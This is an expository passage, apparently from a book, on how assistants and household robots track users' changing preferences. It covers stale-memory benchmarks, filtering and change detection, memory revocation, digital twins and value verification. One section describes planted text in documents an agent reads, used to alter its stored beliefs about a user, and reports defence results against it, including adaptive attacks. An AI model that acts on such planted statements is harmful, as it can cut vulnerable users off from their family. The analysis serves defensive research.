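The correct answers also depend partly on judgement. A language model generated the change in the user's preferences after each event, but a real restaurant owner might want stories more than ever after a fire. Li and colleagues checked 60 questions by showing three people the earlier preference and the user's remarks about the event. At least two of the three picked the intended new preference for 87% of the questions, and all three did for 70%.

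HorizonBench also has no option to ask the user, which would often be the best response. After Rosa's diagnosis, the robot needs to notice that the soup entry is doubtful, but it can ask her what she would like now rather than guess.

### What search and storage miss

Assistants with long histories usually search them for passages related to the current request. This works badly for indirect changes, because the conversation that explains the change may have little in common with the request. A search prompted by Rosa's dinner order would find years of conversations about soup and miss the one about her diagnosis. In HorizonBench, a standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking passages at random would have retrieved it for 22.1%. Searches based on similarity of meaning didn't help the models either. On changed preferences,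 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and between 40% and 43% with any of the search methods.

A memory system can retrieve a person's new statement and still fail the request. LightMem was the best of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, and for everyday requests it retrieved the new statement about 68% of the time. Even then, it failed 79% of those requests. The fault began when LightMem stored the new statement. It found the old statement among the three closest entries in about 60% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update and left the rest in memory alongside the new statements.

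A model can give an outdated answer even when it sees the current information too. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that two Qwen models were less accurate when an outdated statement replaced an unrelated one in what they were shown. Every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the outdated value. The old values in that test often matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it, so the models may have been relying on prior knowledge. The effect could be weaker for Rosa's naps, about which a model has no prior knowledge.

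Marking old entries as invalid should help if the rest of the software uses those marks. According to *StaleBench* (2026), the memory system Graphiti marks old facts as invalid when new ones arrive, but by default ignores the marks when it retrieves facts. A robot built this way could record in September that Rosa no longer naps and keep turning away her daughter's calls.

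## Updating the model without following noise

Rosa enjoyed her neighbour's Thursday visits until he went away in May. When he comes back in November, she is short with him and goes to bed early. If her robot rewrites its entry on the visits after one bad evening, the entry will follow her moods, but if it waits for a dozen, it will keep inviting someone she may no longer want to see. Every method of updating faces this trade-off between following noise and keeping old errors. The right speed depends on how much Rosa's reactions normally vary and how long ago the robot last had evidence.

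### Weighing one visit against the record

A Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, calculates the speed from those two things. It stores an estimate together with a variance, which is the squared error that the robot expects the estimate to have. Suppose the robot measures Rosa's liking for visits on a scale from 0 to 1, and in May its estimate was 0.8 with a variance of 0.04. Her liking may have drifted since then, so the filter first adds a drift variance, here 0.06 for six months:

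0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10

The November visit looks like a 0.2, but one evening is a poor measure of what she likes, so the observation has a variance of its own, here 0.10. The weight that the new observation receives, called the gain, is the estimate's share of the total variance:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.5

The estimate therefore moves halfway from 0.8 to 0.2, to 0.50, and its variance falls to 0.05. If the robot ignores drift, the gain is 0.04/0.14, or about 0.29, and the estimate moves only to 0.63. The variance then falls to about 0.03, so the robot also becomes more confident in an estimate that gives too little weight to the new evidence.

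An estimate of 0.50 does not mean that Rosa has changed her mind. With these variances, the robot should expect a visit in November to differ from 0.8 by about 0.45, so the actual difference of 0.6 is not very surprising. The next visit matters almost as much as this one. A week later, an equally bad visit would lower the estimate to about 0.40, and one as good as the spring visits would raise it to about 0.60.

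The filter can also use what the robot knows about Rosa's life. If she spent part of the summer in hospital, her preferences may have changed more than usual, and the designer could set the drift variance to 0.36 instead of 0.06. The gain then rises to 0.8, and the observation from the same evening moves the estimate to 0.32.

The robot needs values for the two variances, but Rosa alone can't provide enough data to estimate them. The robot could compare pairs of visits a few days apart, which differ almost entirely because of noise, with pairs six months apart, which differ because of both noise and drift. In this example, the squared differences would average 0.20 for the first kind and 0.26 for the second. Estimating that 0.06 gap with a standard error of 0.03 would take roughly 240 independent pairs of each kind. A designer would therefore have to take the variances from studies of other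 people and accept that Rosa may be steadier or more changeable than they are.

Another limitation of the filter is that it models preference change as a series of many small steps, so conflicting evidence leads to an estimate somewhere in between. If Rosa has fallen out with the neighbour, her liking is near 0.2, and if she was just tired, it is still near 0.8. The estimate of 0.50 is a reasonable average of the two possibilities but probably describes neither.

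### Forgetting and change detection

Exponential forgetting is a simpler method that gives each new observation a fixed weight and shrinks the weight of everything older by the same proportion. When observations arrive at regular intervals, the Kalman filter's gain settles at a constant value and the two methods become the same. With monthly visits and the variances above, that value is about 0.27.

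The choice of weight shows the trade-off directly. The table assumes the same noise as before and gives averages over many repetitions.

| Weight on the newest visit | Typical error from noise when nothing changes | Visits needed to get within 0.1 after a sudden fall from 0.8 to 0.2 | Lag behind a gradual fall of 0.02 per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0.27 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.05 |
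| 0.1 | 0.07 | 18 | 0.18 |

No row is best in every column. A change-point detector is meant to avoid this trade-off by averaging over a long record until it finds a change, then starting a new average. The Page-Hinkley test, based on work by Page in 1954, adds up how far each observation falls below the long-run average, minus a small allowance, and keeps the total from dropping below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

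With an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 1.2, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 adds about 0.5 per visit, so the alarm comes around the third visit. If Rosa's liking never changes, noise will set off the alarm roughly once in 95 visits. Doubling the threshold reduces false alarms to about one in 1,200 visits, but delays the detection of a real fall to five or six visits. This is a better trade-off than the fixed weights offer, as long as the change is sudden. If her liking falls by 0.02 per visit, the threshold of 1.2 triggers an alarm at about the sixteenth visit, when her liking is already down to 0.48.

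ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent observations and checks every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while preferences are stable and shrinks after a change, without anyone choosing its length. But with 40 visits on record before the fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and a 5% allowance for false alarms, ADWIN's original formula needs about 17 more visits to detect the change, so it suits a website with thousands of clicks better than a household with one visit a week.

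| Kind of change | Exponential forgetting | Page-Hinkley | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Closes the gap over several observations | Quick, if the threshold is low | Discards the old data, but needs more observations |
| Gradual | Follows at a steady distance | Late, because early steps fall within the allowance | Shortens the window in steps |
| Recurring | Learns the same thing again each time | Raises an alarm each time, then starts again | Discards data that will be right again next season |

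In their basic form, all three methods fail when changes recur. If Rosa refuses evening calls every winter and welcomes them every summer, a method that discards old estimates will make the same mistakes each October and April. The robot needs to keep the old estimate, preferably with the condition under which it held. After an alarm, it can then check whether an earlier estimate fits before it learns a new one.

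A slow average combined with a detector seems best for a household robot. The average handles ordinary weeks, and when the detector raises an alarm, the robot asks about the entry instead of overwriting it. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary question rather than a wrong entry.

### Time-weighted training

The same idea applies to implicit models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without building a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from last week, so if people's preferences have changed, it trains the model toward a mixture of old and new preferences.

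In 2024, Son and colleagues proposed non-stationary DPO, which lets the values in the noisy-choice model change over time. In training, it multiplies each comparison's weight by a discount factor for every step of its age. With a factor of 0.9 per month, a six-month-old comparison counts 53% as much as a new one, and a year-old comparison counts 28% as much. All past comparisons together then carry no more weight than ten months of new ones. Son and colleagues derived limits on the error that drifting preferences cause, and reported better results than ordinary DPO when they simulated drift with existing datasets and reward models. Such simulations can show that the method works when preferences change as it assumes, but not how often real preferences change that way.

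Discounting evidence by its age has the same weakness as exponential forgetting. It discards good evidence about preferences that haven't changed in order to keep up with those that have. If Rosa's taste in food has been stable for decades, last year's dinners are as informative as this week's, but last year's remarks about her mood are no use for judging her mood now.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) later gave different kinds of preference different rates, though for an agent's stored memory rather than for training. It sorts beliefs about a user into three layers. Confidence in a stable belief decays at a rate of 0.01 a day (a half-life of about ten weeks), in a belief tied to a context or project at 0.1 (about a week), and in a passing goal at 0.5 (about a day and a half). The researchers chose these rates by trying different values on separate data. When the system instead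 learned the rates during training, all three moved towards a single value, and the agent followed genuine changes 3.1 percentage points less often. Even the slowest rate looks fast for Rosa and her soup, but each new dinner would renew the belief.

### Revoking a record

Text records need a different kind of update, because "welcomes visits" and "wants to be left alone" can't be sensibly averaged. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory that counts the evidence for and against each record and withdraws the record when the evidence shifts against it. Each record has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim about that subject. For Rosa, the key might be "Thursday visits" and the value "welcome". New evidence with the same key adds one to the support count if its value matches the record's, and one to the conflict count if it differs.

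The system estimates how likely a record is to be valid as (support + 1) / (support + conflict + 2). It revokes the record when this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be very slow to revoke a well-supported record. After 20 good visits and no bad ones, the estimate is 21/22, or about 0.95, and it would take 49 bad visits to bring it below 0.3. A second rule therefore revokes a record if fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes support it, once there are at least three recent outcomes.

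The system archives revoked records, so the agent no longer finds them in ordinary searches but a person can still inspect them. It considers a new value only after three supporting observations. If the old value becomes right again, new evidence can restore it.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on 50 artificial streams of 160 tasks. The agent had to choose a tool for each task, and partway through, the correct tool changed without notice. During the 40 tasks of this reversal, an agent whose memory kept every record active succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, and an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. TEPA succeeded on 95.0%, with about two failures in 40, mostly in the first few tasks after the change. When the researchers switched off revocation, its success rate fell to 21.1%. A version of the test that ran real programs on real files gave nearly the same results.

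A memory that replaced each record with the newest one also scored 0.210. It stored only successes, so after the reversal it had no record of the old tool failing and kept recommending it. A household robot would make the same mistake if it logged the invitations Rosa accepted but not the ones she declined.

#### When memory does harm

The result that an agent can do better with no memory than with an uncorrected one has a simple explanation. Let x be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated record, and let y be the probability that it then follows it. The expected loss from outdated records is x × y. Let b be the gain in success from the records that are still correct, compared with having no memory. Memory does harm when

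x × y > b

If the agent retrieves an outdated record in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses 30 percentage points. If the rest of its memory adds 20 points, the agent would do better with no memory at all.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* gives an idea of how large y can be. When the current statement was paired with an outdated statement instead of an unrelated one, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for the smaller Qwen model and to 87.8% for the larger. That puts y at about 0.55 and 0.12, although the models' prior knowledge may have raised both figures. As the amount of retrieved text grew from about four statements to about 34, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was always included.

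#### What the TEPA tests leave out

TEPA's best results come from favorable conditions. The researchers supplied the keys, so the system never had to work out that "I'd rather have an early night" is evidence about Thursday visits. When they corrupted 20% of the keys, success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. The indirect changes in STALE would be harder still, because a diagnosis of high blood pressure does not share a key with soup.

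The drift tests are also synthetic, with outcomes that follow fixed rules, so they do not show how often TEPA would revoke a correct record because of a bad day. If the recent window held three outcomes, two bad visits would be enough to revoke a record, because one in three is just under 34%. Someone who turns down one visit in five for no lasting reason has a 10% chance of turning down at least two of any given three.

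In the test closest to Rosa's case, users' stored preferences changed partway through. Keeping all records active reduced success during the reversal to 0.138, compared with 0.837 without memory. A fuller version of TEPA, which tests each new record on separate tasks before using it, scored 0.872. Revocation prevented the harm, but over the whole stream this version did no better than having no memory (a difference of 0.002), so the memory brought no benefit to justify its overhead. A robot is also unlikely to be able to test a new belief about Rosa's friendships on separate tasks before using it.

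TEPA also had no advantage when updates were explicit. On a set of plainly stated facts, in which later statements replaced earlier ones, it scored 0.890, the same as a method that kept only the latest statement. Counting evidence is useful mainly when the system has to infer a change from what people do.

### Rewriting notes or retrieving old ones

An agent with a long history can keep a summary that it rewrites as new information arrives, or it can keep the original records and search them when needed. Rewriting a summary can remove outdated claims, but it can also lose or distort correct ones. Keeping the original records preserves the evidence but leaves old claims alongside new ones.

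*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on delivery, restaurant and travel tasks. It used 56 constructed users with over 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, disappear or change between tasks. The agents had to infer these preferences from conversations and from logs of searches, orders and reviews, many of them irrelevant. Each agent attempted every task four times.

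Rewritten notes gave a higher average success rate in 23 of the 27 model configurations. But retrieval of the original records gave a higher rate of succeeding in all four attempts in 25 of the 27. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the pattern:

| What the agent could use | Average success | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Rewritten notes | 45.4% | 25.9% |
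| Retrieved records | 43.0% | 29.9% |

A plausible reason is that a model rewrites its notes slightly differently each time, whereas a search with the same request returns the same records. Rosa might well prefer the method that fails more predictably, since she can learn to work around a robot that always forgets the same thing.

The full history worked best for Opus, but rewritten notes worked better in 14 of the 27 configurations, mostly among weaker models. Condensing the history seems to help models that have trouble using all of it. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the agents the users' true preferences, the Claude models succeeded only 51.2% of the time on average and the DeepSeek models 52.7%, so better updating would still have left many tasks unsolved.

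The advantage of rewriting is clearer when someone states a change outright. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as an agreed refund or a customer's address. In the hardest version, the fact changed between sessions and the agent had to use the latest value. Depending on the type of task, the success rate was 35 to 70% for agents that searched old transcripts by similarity of meaning, 70 to 100% for agents that used rewritten summaries, and 75 to 100% for agents that used a store of facts that overwrote old values.

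Combining the fact store with search scored 50 to 80%, worse than the fact store alone in all three types of task, because the search brought back values that the store had replaced. A robot that corrects Rosa's profile but also searches its old conversations could undo its own corrections. Even when the search found the current value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases.

#### Keeping a history of changes

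Overwriting loses information about how a preference developed. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise that keeps the latest memory for ordinary use and adds a log of revisions. Each entry records the old content, the new content, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. When a request depends on the past, the agent can also retrieve the relevant revisions.

Their test of preferences has 505 multiple-choice questions about ten invented people, with four answers each. In one example, a person likes strenuous hiking, avoids it after an injury, and later prefers easy walks. Averaged over eight models, the log raised accuracy from 47.3% to 49.0%, though one model did worse with it. In a breakdown by question type, accuracy rose by 5.2 points both on questions about how a preference had developed and on questions that combined several scattered preferences. It fell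 by 0.9 points on questions that required choosing between conflicting preferences.

So the log helps an agent reconstruct what happened but doesn't help it much to decide which preference should prevail. For Rosa, the log may be more useful as a way for somebody to see why the robot changed an entry and reverse the change.

### Real changes, passing remarks and planted text

All these methods treat a new observation as evidence about what the person wants. But sometimes an agent should not update its model at all, and being good at tracking changes can make it more likely to update when it shouldn't.

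*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested for this tension in 2,400 histories of simulated or scripted users, covering health, politics, personal values and products. Models had to estimate each user's views after every session. In some sessions the user met new evidence and changed position, and in others the conversation included pressure but no evidence. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following evidence-based changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Both models date from 2024. Access to earlier sessions improved the first score by about 0.09 on average and hardly affected the second.

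The drift score defined by Myakala and colleagues deserves some caution because a model loses marks for following a real change in the user's view. If the view stays the same throughout a session, the model gets full marks whatever it does. Their other measure is easier to interpret. It takes how often a model changes its estimate when there is new evidence and subtracts how often it does so without any, which gives +0.42 for GPT-4o and +0.63 for Claude. But a standard based on evidence suits beliefs about vaccines better than tastes. Rosa may stop liking her neighbour for no reason she could defend, and the robot should still update its model of her preferences.

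A more serious difficulty is text that someone else has planted. Suppose the robot finds a sentence in its records that Rosa no longer wants it to ring her daughter. She may have decided this, meant it only for the week her daughter was on holiday, or been joking after a long call. Or the sentence may come from a document the robot read for her, whose author wanted the robot to believe it. Hossain and colleagues point out that all four cases can look identical when the agent decides whether to update its model.

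A statement isn't trustworthy just because it is the most recent or came through the user's own channel. An outsider can plant a recent statement, and a user may paste in a passage from a document without noticing what it contains. Some real changes in preference also reach the agent indirectly, for example through a summary of an earlier conversation.

Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for any rule that uses only these two clues. If planted statements can match genuine changes exactly on both, then the share of planted statements the rule accepts and the share of genuine changes it rejects add up to at least 100%. A rule that accepts 80% of Rosa's real changes would then accept at least 80% of the planted ones. If the match is imperfect, the minimum total is lower, but it stays above zero unless the clues separate the two completely.

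Getting beyond the limit requires more information. CAPTURE compares a new statement with the whole history of the user's preferences. Besides accepting or rejecting the statement, it can restrict an existing belief to one situation, ask the user when it is too uncertain, or set the statement aside for about two weeks. During that time, the statement doesn't affect the agent's answers. If nothing else supports it by then, CAPTURE drops it.

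On 480 synthetic test conversations, the agent using CAPTURE followed 83.5% of genuine changes, and 11.5% of the planted statements affected its answers. A memory that favoured recent statements followed slightly more genuine changes (85.7%) but was affected by 51.6% of the planted statements. A filter that accepted only statements from the user's own channel followed 74.1% of genuine changes and was affected by 20.0% of the planted statements.

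CAPTURE outperformed the recency rule most on recurring changes and preferences that depend on the situation. When a preference held only in one setting, CAPTURE restricted the old belief 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a memory that marked contradicted claims as superseded.

The security advantage disappeared when an attacker tailored statements to the system. The share of planted statements that succeeded rose to 24.7%, compared with 22.1% for the simple filter, a difference that could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also replayed the real conversation histories of 40 people, though they still supplied the planted statements themselves. CAPTURE again outperformed the superseding memory, but by a smaller margin.

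For Rosa's robot, the evidence supports a higher standard for entries that would do serious harm if planted. The robot can adjust her soup order after a couple of remarks, but it should confirm with her before sharing pictures with someone new. It should not assume that requests to do less are safe, because a planted note that she no longer wants her daughter's calls could cut her off from the person most likely to notice that something is wrong.

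## Checking the model against the person

Rosa's robot's records list the carer as willing to appear in pictures, so it sends the daughter a picture of Rosa and the carer cooking. The carer is furious because nobody ever asked her. The robot acted on its preference model correctly, but the model was wrong about what the carer wanted.

A robot like this needs two checks. Verification tests whether the robot acts according to its model, and validation tests whether the model is true of the people it describes. A robot can pass either check and fail the other. The agents in HabitusMem failed verification because they acted on old preferences that their records correctly showed as retracted.

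### What a proof covers

ETHAN, which Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues published in 2016, chooses between plans for an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency. A separate planner proposes the plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. ETHAN then picks the plan whose violations are fewest and least serious. In one scenario the aircraft has to land at once, and its options may include an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Harm to people ranks worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

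The researchers analysed ETHAN by model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program and tests a logical statement against each one. According to Dennis and Fisher's summary in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), ETHAN selected a plan that broke a principle only when all the other available plans were worse. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because it covers only the cases somebody thought of. If Rosa's robot had three possible actions and four principles, each action could break any of 16 combinations of principles, giving 4,096 cases, which a computer can check easily.

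The proof takes the labels and the ranking as given. If the planner misses the people in the field, ETHAN will land there. The same kind of proof would also succeed if somebody had ranked property above people, because ETHAN would follow that ranking too.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, examined a robot that can step in when people walk towards a hole. On a simulated five-by-five grid, they proved that the robot always reached its own goal. They could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that whenever the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a clear path to that person, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in. This result covers only the robot's beliefs, so its value in a real house depends on how accurate the robot's cameras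 are.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue from their own experience that showing a set of rules to the people concerned and asking them to sign off isn't enough to validate it. They programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. Getting people to safety scored 10, and having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people could find the door only with the lights on, so the small harm was a means to the evacuation and the program ruled the evacuation out.

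Each of those rules looks reasonable, and the designers had missed the consequence. The system's developers couldn't agree on a satisfactory fix. Checking the rules against a concrete requirement, such as that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night, is a much better test than reading them. Rosa might approve a rule that the robot never enters her bedroom, but she would probably reconsider if somebody asked what it should do when she falls in there.

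A proof also covers only the version of the model that the researchers checked. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values should rerun a set of standard scenarios after each change and flag any preference that seems to conflict with ordinary ethics. But somebody has to decide the right answers to those scenarios, and Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) leave the question of what makes a decision good outside the scope of *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Only evidence from Rosa can show whether her entries are true.

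### Predicting choices the model has not seen

The most direct way to check the model is to test whether it predicts choices that were not used to build it. A model with enough entries can reproduce every dinner in its own data and still fail to predict the next one. The robot could learn from Rosa's choices up to the end of August and then predict those of September. Holding back random dinners from the whole year is easier, but it overstates the accuracy of a stale model, because the model has then learned from dinners just before and just after each one it has to predict.

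No model can perfectly predict a person who contradicts herself. The retest ceiling accounts for this. If Rosa repeats 85% of her answers when asked the same questions two weeks later, her ceiling is 85%, and a model that matches 68% of her answers reaches 68/85 = 0.80 of it. That figure is fairer than 68%, but it is easy to overinterpret.

Dividing the model's accuracy (68%) by Rosa's own consistency (85%) gives the model credit for guessing. On questions with two possible answers, random guessing would match 50% of Rosa's answers and score 0.59. The model covers 18 of the 35 percentage points between guessing and Rosa's consistency, or about half. If she says yes to 65% of the questions, a program that always predicts yes scores 0.76, and the model is only three percentage points more accurate than that program.

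The ratio also rises when people answer carelessly. If Rosa repeated only 70% of her answers, the same 68% would give a ratio of 0.97, although the predictions would be no better.

The retest rate isn't even a true ceiling. Suppose that on every question Rosa gives her usual answer 92% of the time and the other one 8% of the time. Two of her answers agree if both are usual or both are unusual, which has a probability of

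0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

A model that always predicted her usual answer would match 92% of her answers and score 1.08. The score can exceed 1.00 because comparing two of her answers includes her noise twice, while comparing one answer with a steady prediction includes it once. A model that scores 1.00 may therefore still have room to improve.

An average over many questions can also hide serious failures on a few. A robot that is nearly always right about food and usually wrong about pictures may still score well, because Rosa eats three times a day and food comes up more often. Rosa may also repeat an answer that isn't true. For example, she may say twice that she doesn't mind the camera because her daughter is in the room both times.

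### Simulations built from interviews

The best-known use of the retest ceiling is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and their views on society. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model used each participant's interview transcript to predict how that person would respond.

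According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the first version of the study put the interview-based simulations at about 85% of people's own consistency on the survey, against about 70% for simulations that had only demographic facts such as age and race. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They scored 150 survey questions, after excluding 27 that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns here come from their percentages:

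| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of the retest rate | Share of the way from the commonest answer to the retest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own earlier answers | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

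The demographic simulation is barely better than predicting the same answer for everybody, even though it reaches 0.76 of the ceiling. The interview makes a real difference, which the last column shows more clearly than the ratio does. A shorter interview may be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript.

Some of this success came from retrieving facts rather than understanding the person. The answers to about one in ten of the scored questions were in the interviews, and about four in ten could be inferred from them. That is fine for a robot, which may also learn what Rosa wants from something she said about another subject.

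The interviews did not help with behaviour in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. So an account of someone's life and opinions told the model little about how generous she would be with real money. A household robot has to predict what people do as well as what they say, which makes this the more worrying result for Rosa. (Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data before it existed, but revised the paper afterwards.)

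### Digital twins on new questions

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that is given one person's data and answers questions in her place. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building digital twins, with 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and much else. The final round repeated 88 questions, and people's answers agreed with their earlier ones at a rate of 81.7%. On numerical scales, an answer one step off counted as partly right. The first twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of the rate for people's own repeated answers.

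In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies with the same people and gave their twins the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to accepting algorithms in hiring.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to the 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
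| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers from each person raised its accuracy by 0.014 compared with using no personal data. Peng and colleagues did not measure a retest rate for the new questions. If it were again about 0.82, the model without personal data would reach 0.90 of that ceiling, higher than the figure that made the first twins look promising.

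The personal data improved the correlation more, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 3, or 3 and 5, each answer is off by one, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order. A market researcher looking for the most likely buyers may need only the order. Rosa needs her robot's model to be right about how much she values privacy, not just whether she values it more than her neighbour does.

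A correlation can also mislead when it is calculated across questions for one person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes this within-person correlation from the correlation across people on one question. The within-person correlation can be high even for a model that captures only common preferences. Nearly everybody prefers a hot dinner to a cold one and a short queue to a long one, so a generic model will rank many of Rosa's options correctly. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's first version used the within-person correlation, which is one reason its result was much higher than theirs.

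The twins also erred in consistent directions. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers were also better informed and more rational than those of the people they modeled, and they rated online targeting as less intrusive. A robot that fills gaps in Rosa's profile with a language model's guesses might therefore share too much.

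Better language models may not solve this. Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none improved the results much. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may not contain much information about the new questions. On *Psych-201*, a later benchmark described in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), giving a chat model a persona likewise didn't improve predictions about individuals.

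Park and colleagues avoided one of these problems. Their combined simulations agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%, whereas the twins in Peng's study were closer to the generic model than to the person. The studies used different models and data, but they also differed in how closely the information given to the simulations was related to what they had to predict. Attitudes in one part of a survey are good evidence about attitudes in another. Rosa's dinners, in contrast, would be a poor basis for guessing her views on resuscitation, so it seems safest to trust a profile for the kind of decision it has already predicted and to test it again before using it for anything else.

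None of these studies measured how soon a model becomes outdated. Peng and colleagues tested their twins up to five months after people had supplied the data, but they asked new questions, so their results don't show how much of the error came from the age of the data.

### A driving test for values

Having a model predict hundreds of random choices is a slow way to find its mistakes. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues (2021) asked how few questions a person could use to check that a robot shares her values, much as a driving test checks a driver on a few well-chosen manoeuvres.

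Suppose the robot decides whether to send a picture by weighing Rosa's privacy against her daughter's reassurance. To Rosa, a unit of privacy is worth 1.8 units of reassurance. Possible pictures offer 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 units of reassurance for each unit of privacy lost, so she would send only the last three. To check whether the robot would make the same choices, we only need to ask it about the pictures at 1.5 and 2. If it would withhold the picture at 1.5 and send the one at 2, its exchange rate must lie between those numbers, so it will agree with Rosa about all six.

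With more considerations, the boundary has more sides, but each of Rosa's choices still rules out some combinations of weights, and many of the choices are redundant. Brown and colleagues proved that such tests work for a robot that acts perfectly on a reward function built from known features. They also tried shortcuts for robots whose reward function nobody can inspect, including tests that focus on critical situations, where a wrong action does the most harm.

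The guarantee disappears if the robot uses a feature that the test leaves out. It might pass both questions and still ignore whether the carer is in the picture. The most informative questions are also the ones Rosa will answer least reliably, because they lie close to her own dividing line. In the noisy-choice model with b = 1, she would choose withholding only 57% of the time at 1.5, where it has an advantage of 0.3, and sending only 55% of the time at 2, where it has an advantage of 0.2. An exact test therefore depends on nearly random answers about pictures where a mistake would hardly matter. Brown and colleagues also consider a looser standard that tolerates small losses, which suits a household better. Rosa could check the robot on a dozen situations where she feels strongly and skip the close calls.

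### Losing confidence during operation

A test before delivery can't detect later changes in Rosa. Fisac and colleagues (2018) gave a robot a way to notice, while it is working, that its model fits a person poorly. The robot predicts where someone nearby will walk by assuming noisy choice. It estimates the consistency parameter b as it works, rather than fixing it in advance, and treats b as a measure of how well its model currently explains the person. When the person moves as predicted, the estimate stays high and the robot can pass fairly close. If she swerves for a reason the model doesn't include, the estimate drops, the predictions spread out and the robot keeps its distance.

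The same calculation works for evening calls. Suppose the model rates answering a call 1.5 higher than refusing it for Rosa. The robot considers two possibilities: the model fits well (b = 2) and she refuses 5% of calls, or her choices don't depend on the model's ratings (b = 0) and she refuses half. The robot starts out 90% confident that the model fits. One refusal lowers that to 46%, and a second to 7.5%. Rosa would then have to accept eight calls in a row to bring it back above 90%.

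That alarm may be too quick. If Rosa has always refused one call in five, two refusals in a row are not unusual, and the designer should have started with a lower b. The drop in confidence also doesn't explain what has changed, but it is a reason to act more cautiously and to ask.

Bobu and colleagues' method for judging corrections applies the same idea to robot arms. If no known feature can explain a push, the robot learns little from it, so it avoids changing the weight of an unrelated feature.

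Neither method helps when a false model predicts well. The robot that blamed Greek food for late deliveries would stay fully confident, because Rosa went on ordering as it expected. Confidence also can't fall without observations. If a robot turns calls away at the time of a nap Rosa has given up, it never sees her accept one.

### When to ask

If an entry has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on it would then do 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.10 × 20 = 2. If interrupting Rosa does 1 unit of harm and her answer would show whether the entry is right, the robot should ask her. More generally, it should ask when the chance of error multiplied by the harm from the error is greater than the harm from the interruption.

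| Entry | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup on Tuesdays | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Quiet hours | 20% | 4 | 0.8 | No |
| Pictures to the daughter | 10% | 20 | 2 | Yes |
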